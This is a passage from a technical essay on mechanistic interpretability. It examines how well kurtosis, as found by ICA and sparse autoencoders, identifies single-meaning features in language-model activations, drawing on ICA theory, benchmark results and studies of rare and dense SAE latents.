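Superposition breaks the argument more thoroughly. Suppose that three independent features with the same kurtosis κ share a plane, with their directions 60 degrees apart. Whitening makes each direction's squared length 2/3. A projection along the first feature takes 2/3 of its variance from that feature and 1/6 from each of the others, so its excess kurtosis is

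(4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36)κ = κ/2.

A projection halfway between two features also has kurtosis κ/2, and so does every other direction in the plane, because the fourth powers of the three cosines always add up to 9/8. A search that maximises kurtosis therefore has no gradient to follow.

This case is unusually symmetrical. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, rare features usually still stand out, but less clearly. If there are ten times as many features as dimensions and all have equal variance, a typical feature supplies only about a tenth of the variance along its own whitened direction. A feature that fires once in a thousand inputs then contributes about 10 to the excess kurtosis instead of 995. ICA also returns at most one direction per dimension, so it misses most of the features.

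The full distribution of x may still contain information about the missing features. Forré proves that it determines the directions of independent non-Gaussian sources even when there are more sources than dimensions, provided that no two share a direction. However, linear projections cannot isolate every source in this case.

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) give conditions under which sparsity solves this second problem. They study networks trained to classify inputs generated from known hidden variables. If at most k variables are active at a time, and no two combinations of k variables give the same compressed vector, sparse coding can recover every variable exactly. The three features in a plane meet this condition for k = 1. When only one is active at a time, the activation vector lies along that feature's line, so its direction identifies the feature. A sparse decomposition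 can therefore succeed even when every projection mixes features and kurtosis is the same in all directions.

### Correlated features

Features of language are rarely independent. Whitening forces the recovered directions to be uncorrelated on the data, so ICA can't recover two correlated features exactly.

Suppose that a "dog" feature fires on 1 per cent of inputs and a "poodle" feature on 0.1 per cent, always together with "dog". The model has a separate direction for each. Treating both as on-off, three readouts are of interest:

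| Readout | Firing rate | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 0.001 | 995 |
| Dog, but not poodle | 0.009 | 106 |
| Dog | 0.01 | 95 |

Poodles and other dogs never occur at the same token, and two rare events that exclude each other behave almost like independent sources. Kurtosis therefore peaks at "poodle" and at "dog, but not poodle". The plain "dog" readout mixes the two, so it isn't a peak, although most people would find it the more natural concept. Maximising kurtosis finds directions that rarely fire together, and these may not match the features the model uses.

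With other correlations, kurtosis varies so little between combinations of features that the search has little basis for choosing one. If two features each fire on 1 per cent of inputs, and half of each feature's firings coincide with the other's, every combination of them has an excess kurtosis between about 95 and 97.

### Features of unequal rarity

Even when all the assumptions hold, kurtosis can rank a mixture above a pure source. An on-off source that fires on one input in 10,000 has an excess kurtosis of 9,995. An equal mix of two such sources responds to two unrelated events but still scores about 5,000, while a pure source that fires on one input in 100 scores 95. An equal mix of up to 105 of the rare sources would score higher than the pure common one.

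Replacing kurtosis with log cosh makes the differences smaller but doesn't change the order. The last column gives the distance between the average of log cosh y and 0.375, its value for a Gaussian. For a spiky projection, this distance can be at most 0.375.

| Projection | Excess kurtosis | Log-cosh distance |
|---|---|---|
| One source, p = 0.0001 | 9,995 | 0.365 |
| Equal mix of two such sources | 4,998 | 0.360 |
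| One source, p = 0.01 | 95 | 0.277 |

This is consistent with the proof, which compares a direction only with its neighbours. Moving from the mix towards either of its two sources raises kurtosis, and moving slightly away from the common source lowers it. Kurtosis can therefore show which of several nearby directions is the purest, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a neuron scoring 5,000 is purer than one scoring 95.

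A search may have to start very close to a common source to find it. As one of the rare sources is mixed into the common one, the excess kurtosis falls from 95 to 94 until the rare source makes up 0.9 per cent of the variance, and then it rises. Above 1.9 per cent, the mixed direction has higher kurtosis than the pure one. A search that starts with slightly more than 0.9 per cent of the rare source therefore moves away from the common source.

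Searching for a complete set of directions avoids this problem in the ideal case. When the directions are at right angles and there is one for every source, each source's squared weights across the set add up to 1. The source then contributes most to the total kurtosis when a single direction has all of its weight, however rare or common the source is. This again requires no more features than dimensions. When there are more, there are too few directions to match every feature, and the rarest features have the greatest influence on the total.

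### How ICA Lens fits its directions

The theory doesn't show how well the search works on a real language model. Liu and Han tested it on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They took a million activations at random token positions from each layer's residual stream, normalised each row, whitened the result and ran FastICA with log cosh on all components at once.

The standard stopping rule accepts a fit only when every component's direction has almost stopped changing between steps, so a few slow or oscillating components can cause an entire layer to fail. Liu and Han also accept a layer if 95 per cent of its components have settled, and they mark the rest as unstable. If a layer fails this test too, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. On GPT-2 Small, the looser rule raised the number of accepted layers from 8 to 10 out of 12 with normalised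 activations, and from 2 to 6 with raw ones.

The search can converge without finding features. With only 1,000 normalised activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict test, one more than with a million. But 1,000 vectors are far too few for reliable results in a 768-dimensional space, because by the earlier estimate a single vector could add about 590 to the kurtosis along its own direction. For Gemma 2 2B, even a million activations is fewer than the square of its 2,304 dimensions (about 5.3 million), so some of its weaker components could reflect individual tokens. Refitting on different text would settle this by showing which components reappear.

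### Random, SAE and ICA directions

Liu and Han then compared the excess kurtosis of three kinds of direction on the same normalised activations: 32,768 random directions per layer, the decoder directions of public SAEs, and the ICA components. In all three models, random projections were close to Gaussian, SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest.

ICA predictably ranked highest, because it searches for non-Gaussian projections. The SAE result is more informative because SAEs weren't trained to maximise kurtosis. The comparison also uses raw projections, so the difference from random directions can't come from the threshold in an SAE's activation function. We would expect this difference if SAE directions line up with rare features of the activations.

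The gap between ICA and SAEs is weak evidence about which has purer units. Liu and Han projected activations onto the SAEs' decoder directions rather than their encoder directions, which can differ from the decoder's to cancel interference. For ICA they used the directions that read out the components, so the comparison favours ICA. Many SAE latents also fire very rarely, and a raw projection dilutes the kurtosis of the rarest features most.

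The ICA components also tend to be only moderately spiky. Among 50 randomly chosen GPT-2 components that Liu and Han list, the excess kurtosis ranges from −1.1 to 298, with a median of about 24. An on-off unit with that median would fire on 3.5 per cent of inputs, several times as often as a typical SAE latent.

### Benchmark results

Liu and Han also had experts label a sample of components and measured how much context each component needs. They tested more directly whether the directions are useful with two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. Since an ICA component can be positive or negative, they split each one into two non-negative units.

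Sparse probing measures whether a few units contain enough information to classify texts, for example as world news or other news. The test picks the k units whose average activations differ most between the two classes, trains a linear classifier on them and measures its accuracy on new texts. Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently beat PCA and ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat SAEs cut down to smaller dictionaries.

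The comparison with PCA matters most because both methods return at most one direction per dimension, but PCA chooses directions by variance and ICA by non-Gaussianity. ICA's better results therefore suggest that non-Gaussianity is the better guide to useful directions. They don't show that each direction has one meaning. For example, a unit that responds to both world news and cooking recipes could do well on a dataset that contains no recipes.

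The second test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a few units affects one class without disturbing the others. It trains a classifier for each class, then sets the units most associated with one class to zero and measures how all the classifiers change. ICA did better than the public SAEs when a small or medium number of units were removed. With larger numbers, the SAEs matched and sometimes beat it. This is to be expected, because the SAEs have much larger dictionaries, so removing the same number of units takes away a far greater share of an ICA basis. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings, and they don't rely on it alone.

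### Overlap with SAE latents

Liu and Han matched each ICA component with the closest SAE decoder direction, ignoring sign, to see whether the two methods find the same directions. Among the 50 components sampled from each model, the median cosine similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44, and the best matches reached 0.68 to 0.75. If 30,000 SAE directions were spread evenly through GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction would be about 0.15. The overlap is therefore greater than chance would produce, but it is partial. At a cosine similarity of 0.44, one SAE direction accounts for about a fifth of the ICA direction's squared length.

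Two units can respond to the same event even if their directions only partly overlap. In GPT-2, a component that Liu and Han labelled "After" had a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest SAE latent, yet that latent was the most active one on the token where the component was strongest. In each of the three models, the nearest latent was active on the component's strongest token for the best-matched and median components, but not for the worst-matched one. Nine examples are too few to show how common this pattern is.

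The units also differ in how long they stay active. In an example sentence about a visit to a bank, several ICA components varied smoothly across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", while most SAE latents peaked at one token or a short span. If both methods find the same direction, that is some evidence that it reflects structure in the activations and not a quirk of one algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the direction has a single meaning, because both methods favour directions with rare, strong activations and could both find the same mixture of rare events.

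## How well kurtosis predicts interpretability

ICA theory gives a reason to expect high-kurtosis directions to be purer than their neighbours, but it doesn't establish that spiky units in a language model are easier to interpret. Testing that requires a separate measure of interpretability. Researchers have used how accurately machine-written descriptions fit a unit, whether a neuron recurs in separately trained models, and how confidently people can label a unit. A unit could score well on any of these and still respond to more than one kind of event.

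### Autointerpretability scores

An autointerpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a unit predicts that unit's activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, computed such scores for SAE latents in small Pythia language models. They recorded each latent's activations on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each. GPT-4 read five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and described what the latent responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation at every token of ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations over those 640 tokens. A latent described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one described as responding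 to actions scored −0.11.

Cunningham and colleagues then correlated the scores with four statistics of the latents' activations, pooling latents from all layers of the residual stream and from dictionaries of five sizes. Their paper gives two different correlations for kurtosis, one in a table and one in the text above it.

| Statistic | Correlation in the table | Correlation in the text |
|---|---|---|
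| Mean | −0.09 | – |
| Variance | 0.02 | – |
| Skewness | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Kurtosis | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Kurtosis is the best of the four predictors according to the text, but skewness is according to the table. Either way, the link between kurtosis and interpretability is weak. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in scores, and 0.24 for about 6 per cent. If kurtosis and the scores were both Gaussian, then in a random pair of latents, the one with the higher kurtosis would have the higher score 55 to 58 per cent of the time.

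The underlying relationship may be stronger than these correlations. A score from only 640 tokens is noisy, and if half of the variance in scores were noise, correcting for it would raise the two correlations to 0.21 and 0.34. Pearson correlation is also a poor fit for kurtosis, because a few very rare latents can have values hundreds of times larger than the rest and dominate the result. For on-off units, kurtosis equals 1 plus the square of skewness, so the two statistics put rare latents in the same order but on very different scales. A rank correlation would avoid this problem because it uses only the order.

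Other differences between latents could also produce the correlation. SAE latents scored far above directions from other methods in the early layers, but only slightly higher in the last layer. If kurtosis also falls with depth, pooling the layers could create a correlation even if kurtosis predicted nothing within any one layer. Firing rate is another possible cause. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, reports that almost none of the frequently firing latents had a clear interpretation. Frequent firing also lowers kurtosis, so the correlation might only reflect how often latents fire. Cunningham and colleagues didn't control for layer or firing rate.

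Another of their experiments suggests that sparser firing does little by itself to improve the scores. They compared SAE latents with PCA and ICA directions, then repeated the comparison with only a fixed number of those directions active on each token, to match the SAE. This limit works like a threshold, so it should raise kurtosis considerably, but it closed only a small part of the gap in scores.

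Another statistic that takes little compute also has a modest correlation with interpretability. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 between autointerpretability and its own alignment score for SAE latents. That comparison used a different language model as the judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### How the scoring can favour spiky units

Half of the test fragments contain the latent's strongest activations, so a description can score well by explaining only those. For example, a latent might fire at strength 10 on closing brackets and at strength 3 on Korean text, which is nine times as common. All of its strongest activations fall on brackets, so GPT-4 describes it as a bracket detector. Suppose each of the five strong fragments contains one bracket firing and each of the five random fragments contains one Korean firing. A perfect bracket detector's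 predictions would then have a correlation of about 0.96 with the latent's activations, even though the description misses half of the firings in the test and nine-tenths of those in the data.

If all ten firings in the test had strength 10, the same description would explain the same five of them, but the score would drop to about 0.70. Uneven strength therefore raises the score, and it also raises kurtosis. The latent that fires at 10 and 3 has about 3.3 times the kurtosis of one that fires equally often at a constant strength. Kurtosis and scores could therefore be correlated even among latents that are all polysemantic.

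Because strong fragments make the test easier, Cunningham and colleagues also recomputed the scores using only random fragments. The scores fell considerably, although SAE latents still did better than the alternatives. In the bracket example, ten random fragments with one bracket firing and nine Korean ones would give a score of about 0.74. But a small random sample rarely includes the strong activations of a rare latent, so the test can understate how well a description fits. Cunningham and colleagues report the correlation with kurtosis only for the mixed scoring. Repeating it with random fragments would show how much the correlation depends on the choice of texts.

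Later work casts doubt on what high interpretability scores mean. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, their latents scored similarly to those from trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept either the latents' directions or their activation patterns random and obtained an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

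A latent in a random model can still respond to one kind of event, because even random weights give different tokens different activation vectors. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe, but its high score then reflects the structure of the text rather than anything the model has learned. Even a perfect correlation between kurtosis and these scores would therefore not show whether spiky units represent features that the model uses. Other tests, such as the one in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), don't use written descriptions.

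### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five versions of GPT2-medium, each trained from a different random start. They compared neurons' kurtosis with whether the neurons appear in all five versions, a property that doesn't depend on descriptions. They expected neurons found in all five to be monosemantic more often than others.

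For each neuron in one model, the study found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. The baseline was the neuron's strongest correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons. A neuron counted as universal if the correlation with its best match exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the four models. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3 per cent.

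The universal neurons had much higher skewness and kurtosis than others in their layer. Most of the rest had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian. Because Gurnee and colleagues measured the neurons before the activation function, a threshold can't explain the difference. The universal neurons also had large negative biases and fired less often, as we would expect of neurons that activate only when a particular feature appears.

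Gurnee and colleagues infer from this pattern that universal neurons are likely to be monosemantic, but they didn't measure monosemanticity separately. When they inspected universal neurons by hand, most had clear interpretations, such as firing when the previous token contains a comma or firing on medical text. These results support the inference for universal neurons, but they don't show how many high-kurtosis neurons outside this small group have a single meaning.

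A neuron can also recur across models without having one meaning. Suppose a neuron in one model responds to commas and medical text, while its best match in another responds to commas and French. If commas supply 70 per cent of each neuron's variance and the events rarely coincide, the correlation between the two neurons is about 0.7. With a baseline below 0.2, the first neuron would count as universal, although 30 per cent of its variance comes from medical text, which the second does not respond to. A mixture could even recur in full if the same two events help predict the same next tokens.

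The definition of universality may favour spiky neurons. A neuron that blends many features has nearly Gaussian activations, and a random mixture of another model's neurons can resemble it almost as closely as any single neuron does, so subtracting the baseline leaves little correlation. A neuron that responds to one rare event is much harder to match with a random mixture, so it keeps most of its correlation. Part of the difference in kurtosis could therefore come from how Gurnee and colleagues selected the neurons.

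### How much context a component needs

To explain the link between kurtosis and autointerpretability, Liu and Han suggest that high-kurtosis units tend to respond to local patterns, such as a particular word, and that such patterns are easier to describe. They tested the first part by measuring how much text each of their ICA components needs.

They call this amount the component's effective receptive field. For each component, they collected the tokens where its value was at least half as large as its maximum and had the same sign, usually about 20 tokens. They then ran the model on shortened texts containing only the final token, the last two tokens, and so on up to the last 11. For each example, they recorded the length of the shortest text that brought the component back among the 15 strongest at that token with its original sign, or 11 if none did. The effective receptive field is the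 average of these lengths.

Components with higher kurtosis had shorter receptive fields in all three language models, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. In GPT-2, a component that responds to the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only one token. Another, which responds to references to a spokesperson, has an excess kurtosis of 24 and needs 5.3 tokens on average.

Firing rate could explain much of this pattern. A component that tracks a topic tends to stay active for many tokens in a row, while a word detector fires only when its word appears. One Gemma component that responds to the word "data" has an excess kurtosis of 234, while another that responds to discussions of immigration policy has one of 6.3. An on-off unit would have the first value if it fired on about 0.4 per cent of tokens, and the second if it fired on about 9 per cent. The annotators labelled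 both components with high confidence, so the topic component's lower kurtosis doesn't mean that its meaning is less clear.

Part of the correlation may also come from how Liu and Han measured the receptive field. ICA scales every component to the same variance, so components with high kurtosis reach much larger values. In one of their GPT-2 tests, a value of about 2 ranked a component 14th at a token. The component for "after" reached values above 22, so it could lose 90 per cent of its strength on a shortened text and probably still count as recovered. A component that never exceeds 4 would drop out after losing about half. The spikier of two components would therefore tend to have a shorter measured receptive field, even if both depended equally on context. Measuring what fraction of its original value each component keeps on the shortened text would remove this advantage.

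The second part of the explanation, that local patterns are easier to describe, gets mixed support from the labels that annotators gave to 50 components from each model. In Qwen, all 31 components with receptive fields of up to 3.5 tokens received high-confidence labels, compared with 9 of the 19 with longer ones. In Gemma, however, 14 of the 43 components with high-confidence labels had receptive fields longer than 3.5 tokens, and at least four of the seven with less certain labels had receptive fields of 3 tokens or fewer. Liu and Han treat the relationship between kurtosis and context as correlational.

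### What the annotators could label

For this audit, Liu and Han drew the components at random from those that had converged, including some from the embedding layer, where a token's vector doesn't yet depend on context. Expert annotators labelled the side of each component, positive or negative, that contained its largest value. They read the texts where the component was strongest, proposed a label, and tested it with new prompts that should or shouldn't trigger the component.

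In one of these tests, the component for "after" had a value of −22.7 at "after" in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, but 1.5 when "through" replaced that word. In another, a component for video-game language reached 21.5 in advice about when to fight a dragon, but only 0.2 in a similarly worded sentence about when to leave before dinner. Such tests are stronger evidence than a list of top examples because they can prove a label wrong.

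Of the 150 components, 127 received high-confidence labels, 8 medium, 7 low, and 8 had no clear interpretation. A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and found 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The second expert also made many labels more specific, for example narrowing one about scientific research and citations to the full stop after the title in a reference.

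The audit had no comparison group of random or deliberately chosen low-kurtosis directions, so it's unclear how many of those the annotators could have labelled. ICA had already selected every component for being non-Gaussian. Some components still turned out to be nearly Gaussian, though, and Liu and Han list the kurtosis and confidence rating of each one. Sorting the 150 by kurtosis gives a small comparison:

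| Excess kurtosis | Components | High-confidence labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Above 1.2, up to 10 | 28 | 24 | 86% |
| Above 10, up to 30 | 59 | 52 | 88% |
| Above 30 | 53 | 50 | 94% |

The largest difference is between the nearly Gaussian components and all the others. Above 1.2, the share rises only slightly, from 86 to 94 per cent, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. So kurtosis may help identify components that nobody can describe, but it does little to rank the rest. A weak overall correlation, such as the one Cunningham and colleagues found, would fit this pattern, because most of the variation in kurtosis lies in the range where it makes little difference.

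The comparison is limited because only ten components fall in the lowest group, and they come from different models and layers. The annotators' software also displayed each component's kurtosis and receptive field, so they may have tried harder or felt more confident when the numbers looked promising. A much better test would be to have an annotator work on a mixture of ICA components and random directions without seeing the kurtosis.

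There are exceptions at both low and high kurtosis. A Gemma component with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 received a high-confidence label for time expressions followed by a change or event. A Qwen component with a value of 184 received only a low-confidence label, as a memorised string in code. Another Gemma component, with a value of 75, fired on some apostrophes, but the annotators could not find a pattern in which ones.

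High confidence also doesn't mean that a component has a single meaning. The annotators gave high confidence to any label that consistently explained a component's behaviour, and a label can list several things. For example, they gave high confidence to the label "Water, Removed" for one GPT-2 component, although the two words seem unrelated. The second expert shortened the label to "water" and gave it 8 out of 10. If the component also responds to "removed", the shorter label is less complete. The prompts are used to test whether the component fires where the label predicts, and this test can miss a second event that nobody thought to include.

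The annotators labelled only one side of each component, but kurtosis is calculated from both. A component that is strongly positive on one topic and strongly negative on an unrelated one could still receive a clear label for its dominant side. The audit would count it as a success, even though the component has two meanings and its excess kurtosis reflects both.

### Projections when latents mix features

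In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) varied the average number of latents that an SAE allows to be active at once, to change how much the latents mix features and see how this affects the projections. They first used synthetic data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned the features correctly. With 5, every latent mixed several features that tended to occur together or to exclude each other. With 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

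The SAE with too few active latents mixes features because this lowers its reconstruction error. With 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct feature directions and the same limit. When one latent has to represent several features, a direction that partly covers all of them leaves less error than one that matches a single feature exactly.

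Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and projected activation vectors onto the latents' decoder directions. They expected a direction that mixes features to have larger positive and negative projections on ordinary inputs, making a histogram of the projections wider. With 10 or 2,000 active latents, the histogram was wide and roughly bell-shaped. With 200, it was much narrower, and SAEs with about 200 active latents were also best at classifying texts using a few latents. With 750, the centre was narrower still, but a large hump appeared at values above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed.

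This result is about the width of a distribution, which kurtosis doesn't measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't compute kurtosis, and they say they use the word "Gaussian" loosely. Their histograms combine many latents, so the shape of a histogram may not match the shape of any single latent's projections.

Width can still affect the kurtosis of one direction if the feature's own firings stay the same size. For example, if a feature fires on one input in a thousand, at ten times the standard deviation of the interference, the earlier formula gives the projection an excess kurtosis of about 8.2. If mixing doubles the standard deviation of the interference, this falls to about 0.6. The histograms therefore give some reason to expect lower kurtosis in raw projections onto mixed latents, but confirming it would require measuring each direction separately.

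For the latents' own activations, the effect can go the other way. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, allowing 200 to be active gives an average firing rate of 0.6 per cent, and an on-off latent at that rate has an excess kurtosis of about 159. Allowing only 10 lowers the rate to 0.03 per cent and raises the excess kurtosis to about 3,270. Yet the latents in the SAE with 10 active appear to mix more features, so choosing between the two SAEs by the kurtosis of their latents would favour the wrong one.

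## When high kurtosis and a single meaning come apart

Activation kurtosis depends on a unit's values but not on which inputs produced them. Suppose a unit fires only on scientific citations, and we record its activations over a million tokens and then randomly reassign them among those tokens. The unit's firings would then fall on unrelated tokens, such as verbs, commas and scraps of code. The kurtosis would stay the same, as would the firing rate, the Gini index and any other statistic calculated from the values alone. A better measure of sparsity would therefore not solve the problem.

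Trained networks don't contain shuffled units, because a unit computes its value from the input, and similar inputs tend to give similar values. The argument therefore shows only that high kurtosis doesn't prove that a unit has one meaning. How often high-kurtosis units lack a single meaning in practice depends on which units training produces.

### One event or ten

Suppose one unit equals 1 on a single kind of event, which occurs on one token in 1,000. Another unit equals 1 on any of ten unrelated kinds of event, each of which occurs on one token in 10,000 and never on the same token as another. Both units fire on one token in 1,000, so the firing-rate formula gives both an excess kurtosis of 995.

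Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. If it were an on-off unit, its excess kurtosis would be about 9,995, ten times that of the unit with one meaning.

A defender of kurtosis can reply that these examples compare a common event with rarer ones. If all events were equally common, kurtosis would rank on-off units perfectly by their number of meanings, because a unit that responded to more events would fire more often and have lower kurtosis. For example, if each event made up one token in 10,000, the excess kurtosis would be 9,995 for a unit that responded to one event, 4,995 for two and 995 for ten.

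But some events in language are much more common than others. The latents in *ContextBench* had firing rates from 0.001 to 2 per cent, a 2,000-fold range, whereas adding a second, equally common meaning only doubles a unit's firing rate. Suppose event rates are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. A random unit with one meaning then has higher kurtosis than a random unit with two equally common meanings 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the second unit has ten equally common meanings, the unit with one meaning has higher kurtosis 76 per cent of the time.

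Kurtosis should therefore correlate positively but weakly with having one meaning, which matches the weak correlations researchers have measured.

### Latents that almost never fire

Glitch tokens and outlier coordinates can produce high values of other kinds of kurtosis without a clear meaning. For activation kurtosis, an example is a group of latents in the SAE that Nanda trained for *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. The group made up about 60 per cent of the SAE's 16,384 latents. Each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they looked uninterpretable. They also shared almost the same encoder direction, which determines what makes a latent fire. For 97.5 per cent of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average direction exceeded 0.95, and on one input 95 per cent of the group fired at once. Leaving out the whole group only lowered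 a score for how well the SAE preserved the language model's predictions from 92 to 91 per cent.

Nanda didn't measure the activation kurtosis of these latents, but their firing rate implies values of about 10,000 or more. Ranking this SAE's latents by activation kurtosis would probably put nearly 10,000 uninterpretable ones at or near the top.

The latents may share one meaning that nobody has recognised. An SAE trained from a different random start developed nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, which suggests that the direction reflects something in the language model. But Nanda found little pattern in the texts that activated it most, and the activation dropped after edits that didn't seem to change a text's meaning. When Nanda forced an SAE's weights to be at right angles to this direction, another group of ultra-rare latents formed around a new direction.

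Bricken and colleagues had found a similar group. In one of their SAEs, firing rates clustered around one in ten million and one in 100,000. Across their SAEs, almost none of the latents in the rarer cluster were interpretable, while almost all of those in the more frequent cluster were. If the latents were simply on or off, their excess kurtosis would be about ten million in the rarer cluster and 100,000 in the more frequent one, so the mostly uninterpretable latents would score about a hundred times higher.

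One commenter on Nanda's post suggests that such latents are dying. Training updates a latent's encoder only when the latent fires, so a latent dies more slowly as it fires less often, and it may take a very long time to stop firing altogether. If training pushes many latents to fire as seldom as possible, they should all move toward a direction in which almost no input reaches the threshold. This would explain both the shared direction and the lack of a theme in the texts.

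Bricken and colleagues observed that longer training kills off more of the ultra-rare latents, which fits this explanation. Nanda's training run fits it less well, because the group's firing rates drifted upwards late in training. If the commenter is right, an enormous kurtosis in such a latent only reflects how close it has come to never firing.

These groups don't appear in every SAE. Nanda later used the same settings on a two-layer model and got some dead latents but few ultra-rare ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports no large group of nearly silent latents in an SAE with 4,096 latents, and no latents that stayed silent for a million tokens. Simon and colleagues managed to train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, but more than 70 per cent of the latents were dead in an SAE for AlphaFold3, a model that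 predicts the structures of biological molecules. Bricken and colleagues warn that counting dead latents misses those that are dead for practical purposes but still fire occasionally, so these results don't show how common ultra-rare groups are in large current SAEs.

A simple precaution is to discard latents that fire below some rate. Barez and colleagues give 0.01 per cent as an example threshold for counting a latent as dead, and add that the threshold should depend on the setting. A 0.01 per cent cutoff would remove Nanda's entire group, but a fixed cutoff can also remove latents that detect rare things.

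*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high). The latent fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples, but its description predicted its firing with an F1 score of 0.97 (1 is perfect). An on-off latent with that firing rate would have an excess kurtosis of about 3,140. A minimum firing rate of 0.01 per cent would keep this latent but exclude an equally good detector of a finding four times rarer. Across the SAE, firing rate and interpretability were uncorrelated.

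### Frequent and graded features

A unit can also have one meaning and low kurtosis. Suppose a unit's value rises linearly with a token's position in a text of fixed length. It takes every value in its range equally often, so its excess kurtosis is about −1.2, even though it measures only position.

Language models seem to contain such units. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mostly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. We can estimate kurtosis from the firing rates they report. If the latents' strengths when they fire are half-normal, the excess kurtosis is about 26 at a firing rate of 10 per cent and 2.4 at 50 per cent, far below the values typical of rare latents.

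Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in 2025 why a sparse autoencoder can have latents that fire very often. A penalty on the number of active latents depends only on their average firing rate, so training can keep a few such latents as long as others fire less to compensate.

Dense latents depend on something in the language model's own activations, although many researchers suspected they were a by-product of SAE training. Sun and colleagues took the directions of the dense latents in one layer, removed them from the language model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect.

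Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, one active when a quantity is high and the other when it is low. If the quantity is Gaussian and the latents split it at its mean, each latent has an excess kurtosis of about 2.4, while the quantity itself has 0. These values are the same whether the quantity stands for one thing or many.

Sun and colleagues could identify what some dense latents track. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Another group affects predictions of tokens with a particular first letter. One latent in this second group fires on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with "r". Another mainly affects tokens that begin with "br" and fires on 0.6 per cent. If both were simple on-off units, the "r" latent would have an excess kurtosis of 1.4 and the "br"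 latent 162. Both patterns are easy to describe, but the "br" latent scores over a hundred times higher because it fires less often.

The function of other dense latents is hard to recognise from the texts that activate them. The combined activation of one pair closely follows the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how uncertain its prediction is. When Sun and colleagues removed the pair's direction from the activations, the entropy fell. It fell much less when they held the model's normalisation scale fixed, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through normalisation.

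Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a second example, from a transcoder with 30 million units. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a model's MLPs instead of rebuilding its own input. Anthropic's researchers found plausible interpretations for six of the ten most frequently active units, including newlines, commas and words that carry content. They were surprised that such units existed, because they expected a transcoder of that size to split them into many rarer ones.

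Researchers sometimes look for latents that fire often. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches for latents specific to one language, and considers only those that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens in at least one language's texts. A search for high kurtosis within those texts would miss many of the latents this method selects.

Some dense latents make it hard to say what counts as a single meaning. Sun and colleagues describe a pair in which one latent seemed to track facts about casinos and the other the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents seemed to track healthcare and press conferences. The researchers strengthened each latent while the model was writing, and a language model judged which of the two topics the result resembled. When the judge was given examples from the same text, it rated only 4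 per cent of cases unclear, compared with 71 per cent when the examples came from other texts. The pair may serve one function, tracking the current topic, but it is polysemantic by the definition used so far because it has no fixed topic.

This doesn't make low kurtosis a good sign. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Smith and colleagues found that latents that fired more often generally had lower interpretability scores. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest average share of the total activation were less interpretable than the rest.

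Removing frequent latents doesn't necessarily help, though. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that largely eliminated them, but worried that training might split each one into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret. If an on-off latent that fires on 20 per cent of tokens were split this way into twenty latents that each fire on 1 per cent, excess kurtosis would rise from 0.25 to 95, but the new latents would be no easier to interpret.

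### Clean at the peak, mixed below

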